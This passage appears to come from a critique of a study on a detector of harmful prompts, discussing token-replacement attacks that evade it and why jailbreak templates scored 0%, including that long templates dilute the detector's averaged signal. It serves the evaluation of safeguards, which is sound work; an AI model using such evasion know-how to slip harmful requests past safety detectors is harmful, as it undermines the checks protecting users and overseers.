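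Successful attacks also need checking, because ten replacements can change most of a short request, and some prompts that passed the detector may no longer have been harmful.

The 0% result for jailbreak templates may come from another weak test. The detector averages over all the tokens, and templates make a prompt longer, so ten replacements could change two-thirds of a 15-token request but only 7% of a 150-token template. Thapliyal suggests a different explanation, that templates spread the harmful signal over many tokens. A fairer comparison would let the attacker change the same share of tokens in both, and run the search until the score stopped falling.
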